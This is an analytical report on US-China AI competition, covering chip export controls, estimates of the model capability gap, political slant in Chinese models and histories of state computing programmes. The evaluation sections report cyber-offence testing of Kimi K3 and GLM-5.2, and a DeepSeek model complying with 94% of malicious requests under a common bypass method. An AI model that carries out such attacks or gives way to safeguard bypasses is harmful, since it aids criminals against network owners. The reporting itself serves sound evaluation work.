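An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a technology may go to foreigners. The United States first applied one to advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the department banned those too. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop traders from passing chips on, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. By then the stated aims had broadened to include delaying China's development of advanced AI, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

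Washington then both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with limits for most countries, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. Washington also agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 in China, and Beijing again held up imports. According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval. Later that month its chief executive said that approval had come and production would restart.

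Chinese companies could not buy the best chips anywhere without a licence, but they could generally still rent them. On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to close that gap. The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 H100s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. If a data centre won't disclose its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well.

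The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Chinese labs felt the effects quickly. A Shanghai investor called the new rule and the American campaign against distillation a short-term "total lockdown", and a technology analyst expected acute pressure on the training of large models. Neither said how long the delay would last. Companies that build applications on existing models reported little impact. These are early impressions, because existing rental deals have a 90-day period to obtain a licence, ending in mid-February 2027, and the rule has not yet had its full effect.

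### Whether controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

Supporters of export controls point to China's limited chip production. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's stock at the end of 2025. The Council overstates its case when it adds that Huawei would still make less than half of Nvidia's output if it raised chip production a hundredfold by 2027. On the 2026 estimates above, a thirteenfold rise would reach half. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that chip factories cannot meet world demand, which gives Washington more reason to care where each chip goes.

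Critics reply that a Chinese lab with no access to Nvidia becomes a guaranteed customer for Huawei. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese labs to rely more on domestic chips. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre, to run models rather than train them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called such a shift a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that broad limits could also push third countries towards Chinese technology.

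Supporters of the controls probably have the stronger case for the next few years. DeepSeek's order alone equals half of all the chips of that model that Huawei can make in 2026, by the institute's estimate, and would provide only about as much computing power as Horinger has now. Huawei has enough customers but lacks memory and advanced chipmaking machines, both of which American controls cover. The critics' case gets stronger towards 2030, because Chinese memory production is growing fast. But looser controls might not keep Chinese labs dependent on Nvidia, because Beijing evidently wants a domestic industry anyway. It held up imports of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow them.

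Slowing the supply of chips also does not necessarily slow model development. After four years of controls, the best Chinese open-weight models were still only months behind.

### Location, ownership and legal reach

The location of a data centre is a poor guide to which government controls its compute. For example, the Emirati company G42 is building a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which it will operate with American companies and which OpenAI is to use in part. Counting by location assigns this capacity to the United Arab Emirates, while counting by owner may assign much of it to the United States. The Emirati government could cut the power or send soldiers to the site, and the US government could refuse to license the next shipment of chips.

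American law also applies to chips after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts providing restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, its operator needs American permission even for chips installed long before, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rules also depend on who owns the data centre. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for advanced Nvidia chips, but an American company building in Malaysia does not if the exporter files monthly reports. These rules work by threatening to cut off future supplies, so they are most effective against operators who need more chips and least effective against a government willing to make do with the chips it has.

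Private ownership does not prevent state control either. If the Defense Production Act allows an American president to redirect private compute, taking 5% of what the five largest American owners held at the end of 2025 would give a government project about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China. The Chinese government decided whether Chinese companies could import the H20, though it owned neither the companies nor the chips. Officials in either country who took over a data centre would still need the model weights and the engineers who know how to use them.

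## Tests of models from rival states

Testers compare the capabilities of American and Chinese models by giving them the same tasks. In late 2026, most testers put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind the best American ones, with individual estimates ranging from three to nine months. Other testers check whether a model's answers reflect a government's views.

### Votes, scores and months

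Arena is a website where users put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into ratings. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one had 1,464. On this scale, a 400-point lead means voters prefer the stronger model ten times as often as the weaker one, so a 39-point lead means they prefer it about 56% of the time, a difference that someone who tried both models once could easily miss.

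Expressing such a lead as a percentage is a mistake because the rating scale has no natural zero. Thirty-nine points is 2.7% of 1,464, but if Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in voters' preferences. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. If that figure comes from ratings like these, it doesn't show how much less capable the Chinese models are.

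Users also tend to vote on what they can judge quickly. Most can tell which of two letters reads better, but few can check a proof or a software fix. Arena's operators now run a second ranking, Agent Arena, which uses signs of success or failure in real work sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands, instead of votes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall in early November 2026, after some 17,500 sessions, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

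Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, avoid the problem of hasty voters, but the choice of tasks can change the result a great deal. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the older version of a combined index of benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version on 27 October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, though neither model had changed.

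One likely reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on how Chinese labs keep up, describes how AI companies commonly buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because K3.1 Pro also did badly on some of the new tests when Moonshot ran them itself. In Moonshot's results, it trailed Opus 5.5 by 9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 21 on the refined version that replaced it in the index, and by 25 on a new test of scientific research tasks. If Artificial Analysis got similar scores, the last two tests alone would produce about half of the 12-point gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and computer work, K3.1 Pro was within a point of Opus 5.5 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

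The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, found a similar spread in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school contest mathematics (SMT 2025) | public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
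| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 is about level with the American models in mathematics and science, where every model scores close to full marks. On the last two tests in the table, where no model comes close to full marks, it scores about half as much as GPT-5.5. People can therefore cite different parts of the table to argue that China has caught up or that it has not.

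Z.ai put the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result. However, its staff ran the downloaded weights on their own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two other tests, so a careless set-up probably doesn't explain the difference.

A lag in months is the time since American models first reached the level that a Chinese model has now. It's easier to grasp than a score, but it depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the leaders release a model scoring 40 in January and one scoring 50 in June, and a follower releases one scoring 45 in October. The follower beats the January model but not the June one, so it is between four and nine months behind. A straight line through the leaders' scores reaches 45 in mid-March, which gives a lag of six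 and a half months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers a fitted line because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing, but admits that it hides sudden jumps.

### Estimates for 2026

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal to a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

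Two lower estimates from 2026 do not measure China's overall lag behind the United States. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but only on hacking tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underrated the open-weight models.

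Most estimates of the lag from late 2026 are close to the long-run average. Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. The exception is EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026), which gives 93 days. K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, so the American model it matched dates from late July. The article doesn't name that model, and if it wasn't the best available in July, the lag behind the frontier is longer than 93 days.

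The gap in scores has grown since October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new Artificial Analysis index and K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 18 points. EconoTimes still reports a gap of 11 to 12 points, which matches the October standings and is probably out of date. Tom's Hardware mentions a nine-month lag, which is a projection of what chip controls and barriers to distillation might do and has not been measured.

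A constant lag in months can hide a widening gap in ability. If American labs improve twice as fast as before and Chinese labs stay six months behind, the difference between their models is twice as large. Still, the estimates give little support to the idea that China is about to catch up. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations showed Chinese models behind throughout the past year, while people kept describing China as catching up.

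### The joint test of Kimi K3

A few months' lead probably matters most in hacking, which is also where two governments have tested a Chinese model together. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, improved only modestly on an older DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Kimi K3's release in July 2026.

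The testers first used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

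The testers then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Chinese models are also cheap to run. In AISI's earlier tests on the same network, a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first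 few failures might alert the owner, and retrying would then help much less.

The comparison also favours the American models in one respect. To measure their full ability, the testers switched off the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Kimi K3 was therefore not compared with the closed models as their developers normally serve them. The test is a fair guide to what the American government or a trusted partner could do with the best models. But Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal with only an ordinary account might find the weaker Chinese model more useful than the American ones.

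Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. Moonshot has since published results on the same benchmark in which its newest model, K3.1 Pro, still scored lower (74.7) than Opus 5.5 (91) and GPT-6 Astra (100). These scores can't be compared with the 32%, because Moonshot may have run the test differently.

### Unreleased models and distillation

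Testers can only date a model from its release, which comes after the lab has finished it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to publish quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, for a total of eight or nine. The two months are a personal estimate, but the lead is probably longer than the gap between release dates. American labs have more reason to wait, because they sell access to closed models and face pressure to test them for dangerous abilities.

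Chinese labs also withhold capabilities from the models they publish. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the company's internal test, the published model solved 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. A government that could demand the unrestricted version would have a better hacking tool than any outsider has tested. None of these comparisons include either country's secret military models.

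Distillation also makes the gap uncertain. If a Chinese model is good partly because its developer trained it on the outputs of American models, its score overstates what the developer could do alone. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP that starts from computing power. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which, based on past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP calculated that distillation shortens this lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the one that testers observe.

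That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because clever engineering could close the same gap. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from a frontier model are a useful starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a congressional committee much the same, citing published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise. IFP's figure is probably best read as an upper estimate for distillation alone. According to ChinaTalk, the total benefit of following the leading labs is larger, since a lab that waits can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others paid to discover.

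The Kimi K3 results fit the view that distillation, or training on another model's answers, matters more for some skills than for others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness in hacking. American companies block many requests for attack code, so a lab that trained on their models' answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming but few of attack code. Moonshot's shortage of chips, or a decision to focus on paying customers, could explain the pattern equally well.

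How a Chinese lab reached its present level makes little difference to another country's security today. It would matter if American labs slowed down or cut off access to their models' outputs, because a lab that mostly follows them would also slow down, while one with its own methods could catch up.

### Political slant in answers

A model can also spread a government's influence to people who have no dealings with that government. In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI found that several DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison (NIST, 2025).

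A ratio alone doesn't show how often a model repeats the party's narratives, because 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% are both four to one. It does imply that the American models repeated some of them too. American companies have no obvious reason to promote these narratives, so those answers probably came from the models' training text. A skewed answer is therefore weak evidence that a government told the developer what to do.

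Chinese rules require developers to filter political content. A company can comply by running a separate program that blocks or replaces answers on its website, but that program doesn't affect downloaded copies of the model. A company can also train the model itself to refuse certain subjects, in which case downloaded copies refuse them too. Comparing the website with a downloaded copy would distinguish the two methods. CAISI used downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models in its later assessment of GLM-5.2. If it also did so in 2025, a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the fourfold difference.

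Training data can produce a slant even if officials and the developer have no contact. A model learns from the text its developer collects, and a government changes what text is available when it censors the press and publishes a great deal of its own material. This should affect American models too, especially when they answer in Chinese. A tester could put the same questions to Chinese and American models in several languages. If every model gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese, the cause would probably be the training text. A difference between Chinese and American models in the same language would have to come from something else, such as filtering or the developers' choices.

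Deliberate design means someone chose to make a model promote a view beyond what the law requires. A model's answers are weak evidence of this, because a developer that wanted to please officials and one that only feared a fine might train identical models. An investigator would need the instructions given to staff, the training examples or testimony from someone involved.

CAISI's list also contains only Chinese narratives, so a model that repeated every misleading statement from the White House could still get a perfect score. American developers choose their training text and write rules for how their models discuss politics, so there is no reason to assume that their models are neutral. A French or Indian official choosing between American and Chinese models would want a test with narratives from both governments, written and marked by people who work for neither.

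Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation. How much a slant matters depends on what people use the model for. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, but guests asking for a refund seldom raise political topics such as Taiwan. The same model in a school or a newsroom would have far more chances to mislead. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, and CAISI notes that they can remove refusals from an open-weight model. When a fluent answer leaves out an inconvenient fact, the omission is harder to spot and probably harder to correct.

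A government can influence a model's answers without controlling how the model is used. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. A developer whose safeguards fail so easily has little control over what others do with its model, and its government has even less. A copy running in Nairobi may repeat the Chinese government's view of Taiwan, but the owner of the computer decides what the model is used for.

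Outside testers might never get access to a much stronger system, and its answers to political questions would be little evidence of who controlled it. A model that gave a fully candid account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings could still run on an army's servers and be controlled by that army.

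## Histories of earlier state computing programmes

In the 1980s the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain each funded a national programme in advanced computing. Their main goal was intelligent machines, but none got the machines it had hoped for. Soviet planners had already spent years trying and failing to build a computer network to run their economy. People remember these four cases largely because they disappointed, so this section also covers two successes, the American atomic bomb project and a Japanese chip-making consortium.

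### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation Computer Project in 1981 and launched it a year later. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the original plan as a multibillion-dollar effort, comparable to the moon landing, to leapfrog American technology with computers that could think, talk and obey spoken commands. The actual budget was far smaller. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts it at 54.15 billion yen ($417 million), with about 100 young engineers.

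Computer manufacturers lent those engineers to a central institute, ICOT, for three years at a time. ICOT committed to logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. For example, given a list of people's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out the grandparents. The plan was for special hardware with many processors to make huge numbers of these inferences at once.

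ICOT did build such hardware. The computing blog A Digital World lists five parallel machines, along with a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. But ordinary Sun workstations and Intel-based computers became faster than the special machines. In June 1992 a New York Times story, reprinted by San José State University, described the project as fizzling out. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once called it reckless now complained that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals".

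Whether the FGCS project failed depends on its goal. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and was paying for basic research that would benefit everyone. The official evaluators also judged the project mainly as research, but they disagreed about its method. *Evaluation Report* calls the exclusive focus on logic "a real bargain" in view of the results. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* credits the project with bringing Japanese researchers into the international community, but finds that fixed phases and milestones, which suit industrial development, handicapped ten years of basic research. It is fair not to judge basic research by sales, but the talking, thinking computers were a research goal, and the project never produced them.

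### America's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993

The American programme came from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. His director, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress to fund the programme, and members there were alarmed about Japan. One congressional aide told Cooper his first request, for $50 million, was too small. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly", although he and Kahn had both visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path.

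This account comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The historians never got full access to the agency's files and found better documents in the garages and attics of former staff. Roland and Shiman put the programme's total cost at $1,000,417,775.68, about 2.4 times that of the Japanese project.

DARPA promised machine intelligence and three military uses for it: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Cooper insisted on the three uses because a budget request had to promise visible results, but Kahn thought nobody could predict what research would yield. The plan included both men's ideas without reconciling them. Managers tried at least eight schemes for running the programme, and Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had written the plan,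 all left within months of each other in 1985. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987.

Parts of the initiative worked well. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their targets, and the navy got two useful planning systems. A logistics program was reportedly valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI under the initiative. But computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) lagged, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The initiative ended without an announcement on 30 June 1993, well after DARPA had redirected its efforts to faster machines for scientific calculation.

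The initiative also left out computer networking for most of its duration. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding.

### Britain's Alvey programme, 1983–1987

Japan's Fifth Generation project was civilian, open to foreigners and had no planned commercial products, but American experts portrayed it as an economic threat, and policymakers across the developed world believed them. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, describes what followed as an arms race that lasted more than a decade.

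Britain's Alvey programme was named after John Alvey, who had led the committee that proposed it. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, describes it as a five-year, £350 million programme. The government favoured competition and opposed picking winners, yet it paid competing firms to collaborate on a few selected technologies. By December 1984 about 50 firms were taking part, most with both civil and defence business, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1984). Officials also set up clubs to give other companies a first look at the new techniques.

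That collaboration is the best-documented result, but it's weak evidence of success because firms will usually collaborate when a government helps to pay. The programme was due to end in June 1988, and a committee worked on plans for a successor. But in 1987 a new team at the trade department outlined a different research policy, and attention turned to Esprit, a joint European programme.

### The Soviet network plan, OGAS

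The Soviet plan began with the domestic problem of directing a whole economy from the centre. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* recounts that in October 1961 a group of mathematicians, economists and computer specialists produced a book, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, which proposed a wide range of uses for computers. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed the most ambitious scheme, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. According to the New East Digital Archive, it was to have some 20,000 mainframes at major production sites, sending data through hundreds of regional centres to a central processor.

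The Soviet Union had only 5,500 working computers in January 1970, compared with 62,500 in the United States, according to The Digital Antiquarian. Glushkov was therefore asking for more than three times the country's existing stock.

When Party leaders debated Glushkov's plan for a national computer network, the finance minister objected that computers could already switch the lights in hen houses on and off and that nobody needed a national network of them. The BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) reports a rumour that his real worry was losing power to the Central Statistical Agency. Party leaders rejected the proposal, and Glushkov campaigned for another 12 years but never got the money. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces the various plans through a "maze of Party and government agencies" that kept revising them. Meanwhile, a few cities got local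 networks and ministries built their own systems. The one at the Ministry of Radio Industry became a model for nine defence ministries.

State funding did not in itself cause earlier computing programmes to fail. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* credits well-managed state subsidies for the American ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet that went online in 1969. The agency that funded ARPANET later ran Strategic Computing.

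### Two successes: the atomic bomb and the memory chip

The American government started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Physicists were doing table-top experiments in 1939, and by late summer 1945 the country had a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. The army ran the project and hired private companies to build and operate the plants. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report, puts the cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. In the peak year the project took 1% of federal spending, which was then roughly two-fifths of national output, so it took about 0.4% of national output. Its share of all research spending depends on what counts as research, because most of the money went on factories for uranium and plutonium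 and only a small part on laboratories.

The Japanese consortium also began with fear of a rival. A senior member of Japan's telephone company, NTT, visited IBM and came away believing he had seen a one-megabit chip meant for IBM's next computers. MITI then brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to develop chips with far more components. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts the budget at about 70 billion yen over four years from 1976, of which the government paid 29 billion. Researchers from the five firms and a state laboratory worked in one building.

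The consortium finished on schedule. In the 1980s its members took the lead in memory chips of 64K (about 64,000 bits) and larger, according to the Computer History Museum's *Consortia Pursue Storage R&D Projects*. It is hard to say how much credit MITI deserves for that lead, because the firms paid for most of the work and NTT already had its own chip project.

Japan's success with memory chips made the Fifth Generation look far more threatening than it was. Roland and Shiman report that many Americans expected Japan to repeat in AI what it had done in microelectronics. A mistaken or exaggerated report about IBM had thus helped to start the Japanese consortium, whose success then helped win support for Strategic Computing. The United States also copied the consortium. It relaxed its antitrust law, and American chip makers formed their own consortium, SEMATECH, according to the Semiconductor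 History Museum of Japan.

### Why programmes stall

People who study such programmes offer six main explanations for stalling. The table shows whether each explanation fits each of the six cases. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to decide.

| Explanation | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Alvey | OGAS | Manhattan Project | Chip consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on one technical approach | yes | no | no | partly | no | yes |
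| Commercial hardware overtook it | yes | partly | unclear | no | no | no |
| Goals changed with those in charge | no | yes | at the end | partly | no | no |
| Ministries or offices blocked one another | no | partly | unclear | yes | no | no |
| Money ended as the rival's threat faded | no | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Too few willing customers | yes | partly | unclear | yes | no | no |

The Fifth Generation and the chip consortium each relied on a single technical approach, but this hurt only the Fifth Generation. The consortium tried to put more components on silicon chips, as every chip maker in the world was doing, and firms could sell each improvement straight away. ICOT had picked an approach that few people outside research used. The Manhattan Project's leaders had enough money to hedge by pursuing both uranium and plutonium. When their first plutonium design failed in 1944, they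 switched to another.

Commercial hardware threatens any programme that builds special machines, because millions of customers pay for each new generation of ordinary computers, while a single agency has to fund improvements to a special machine. Strategic Computing had a milder version of this problem. Its researchers asked for dedicated AI computers just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations, and a later version of its experimental vehicle ran on a commercial laptop. Glushkov, by contrast, had too few computers of any kind.

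Changing goals and feuds between offices caused most of the damage to the American and Soviet programmes. Within DARPA, Kahn and Conway fought for control, and Cooper split the work between separate offices, although the plan depended on combining its parts. Fuchi's project was too rigid, keeping to its plan for a decade while computing changed.

Fear of a rival seems to explain the start of state programmes much better than their end. There is almost no evidence that governments cut funding once a rival stops looking dangerous. A general deficit-reduction law forced the cuts to Strategic Computing in 1986 and 1987, when Americans were still very worried about Japan, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered.

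A lack of customers fits the pattern best. The army wanted the bomb and the five chip makers wanted better chips, while the Soviet ministries that would have had to supply OGAS with data preferred their own systems. Strategic Computing is a mixed case. Cooper and Kahn chose military uses without listening closely to the armed services, but the planning tools the navy wanted were among the programme's clearest successes.

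### What the successes had in common

The atomic bomb and memory chip programmes both succeeded, and both had a fixed goal that anyone could check. The bomb had to explode, and the chip had to store a known number of bits. There is no such test for "machine intelligence". The bomb's designers could also change almost everything except the goal. ICOT, the institute that ran Japan's Fifth Generation project, fixed its method and milestones in advance but left its goal grand and vague.

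The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon programme and with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, looking at the customer, the perceived threat and the clarity of the goal. The Manhattan Project had a single buyer that would pay whatever a working bomb cost, while households and power companies can refuse a new energy technology that costs too much. The energy programmes cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than five times as much as the bomb, and most observers consider them less successful.

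Secrecy also had unusually few drawbacks for the bomb project. No company sold atomic bombs, so the government had no customers to lose and no commercial rival making a better bomb. A state programme can succeed without secrecy, however, as the chip consortium did by making products in demand worldwide.

Six cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, so the same outcomes fit many different theories. The cases also can't give the odds that a new programme will succeed, because historians write about famous programmes and forget ordinary ones. They can disprove sweeping claims, such as that state funding always fails or that copying a successful programme guarantees another success. Japan launched a series of projects modelled on the consortium when its chip industry slumped in the 1990s (Fujimura, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*,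 2009), but the industry never regained its lead.

Verdicts on these programmes could also change with time. Both the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing invested heavily in machines with many processors working in parallel, which is how today's AI chips work. The planners were partly right about the hardware, decades early, though today's chips developed from graphics cards for video games. They were mostly wrong about the software, because today's AI learns from data instead of following hand-written rules.

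### "A Manhattan Project for AI"

Since the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, American officials have often repeated the comparison. The National Interest (2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright drew explicit parallels with the project, though it argues that China is the country applying its lessons. People use the phrase loosely. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, note that it has been used for both military plans and the private lab DeepMind's pursuit of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* found calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, on subjects from cancer to solar power.

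The analogy with the Manhattan Project is most useful for security and construction. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* notes that the army built and guarded secret cities so that scientists could work, and argues that it could play a similar role again. A government can supply the land, power and protection from spies that data centres need. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power by about two years.

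The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails on funding. A Manhattan-sized budget, at 0.4% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion a year today. Large American technology companies are expected to make more than six times that much in capital expenditure in 2026. In 1942 only the government would pay for a bomb, so the project depended on public money. The same share of the economy today would add modestly to what companies already spend, unless the government also took control of their chips. In late 2025 President Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a national campaign to use AI in science. Zhang, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, objected that Washington was queuing to buy services from technology companies instead of owning the source of innovation.

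AGI also lacks the clear endpoint that the atomic bomb had, because people disagree about what would count as reaching it. Secrecy would do much more damage now, because frontier labs sell to the public and compete for researchers who could work elsewhere. A lab that began working in secret would lose customers and probably staff.

### Whether taking over is easier than starting from nothing

Today's governments are in one respect much better placed than Glushkov or Fuchi, because private companies have already built the systems, bought the chips and found the customers. A government that took over a lab, as some American proposals for state ownership would allow, would start with a working product on current hardware. Buying shares in existing companies, as China's guidance funds do, is a lighter form of state involvement that also avoids building a separate state laboratory that could fall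 behind the market. The Manhattan Project also relied on existing companies, including DuPont, which built and ran the main plutonium plant.

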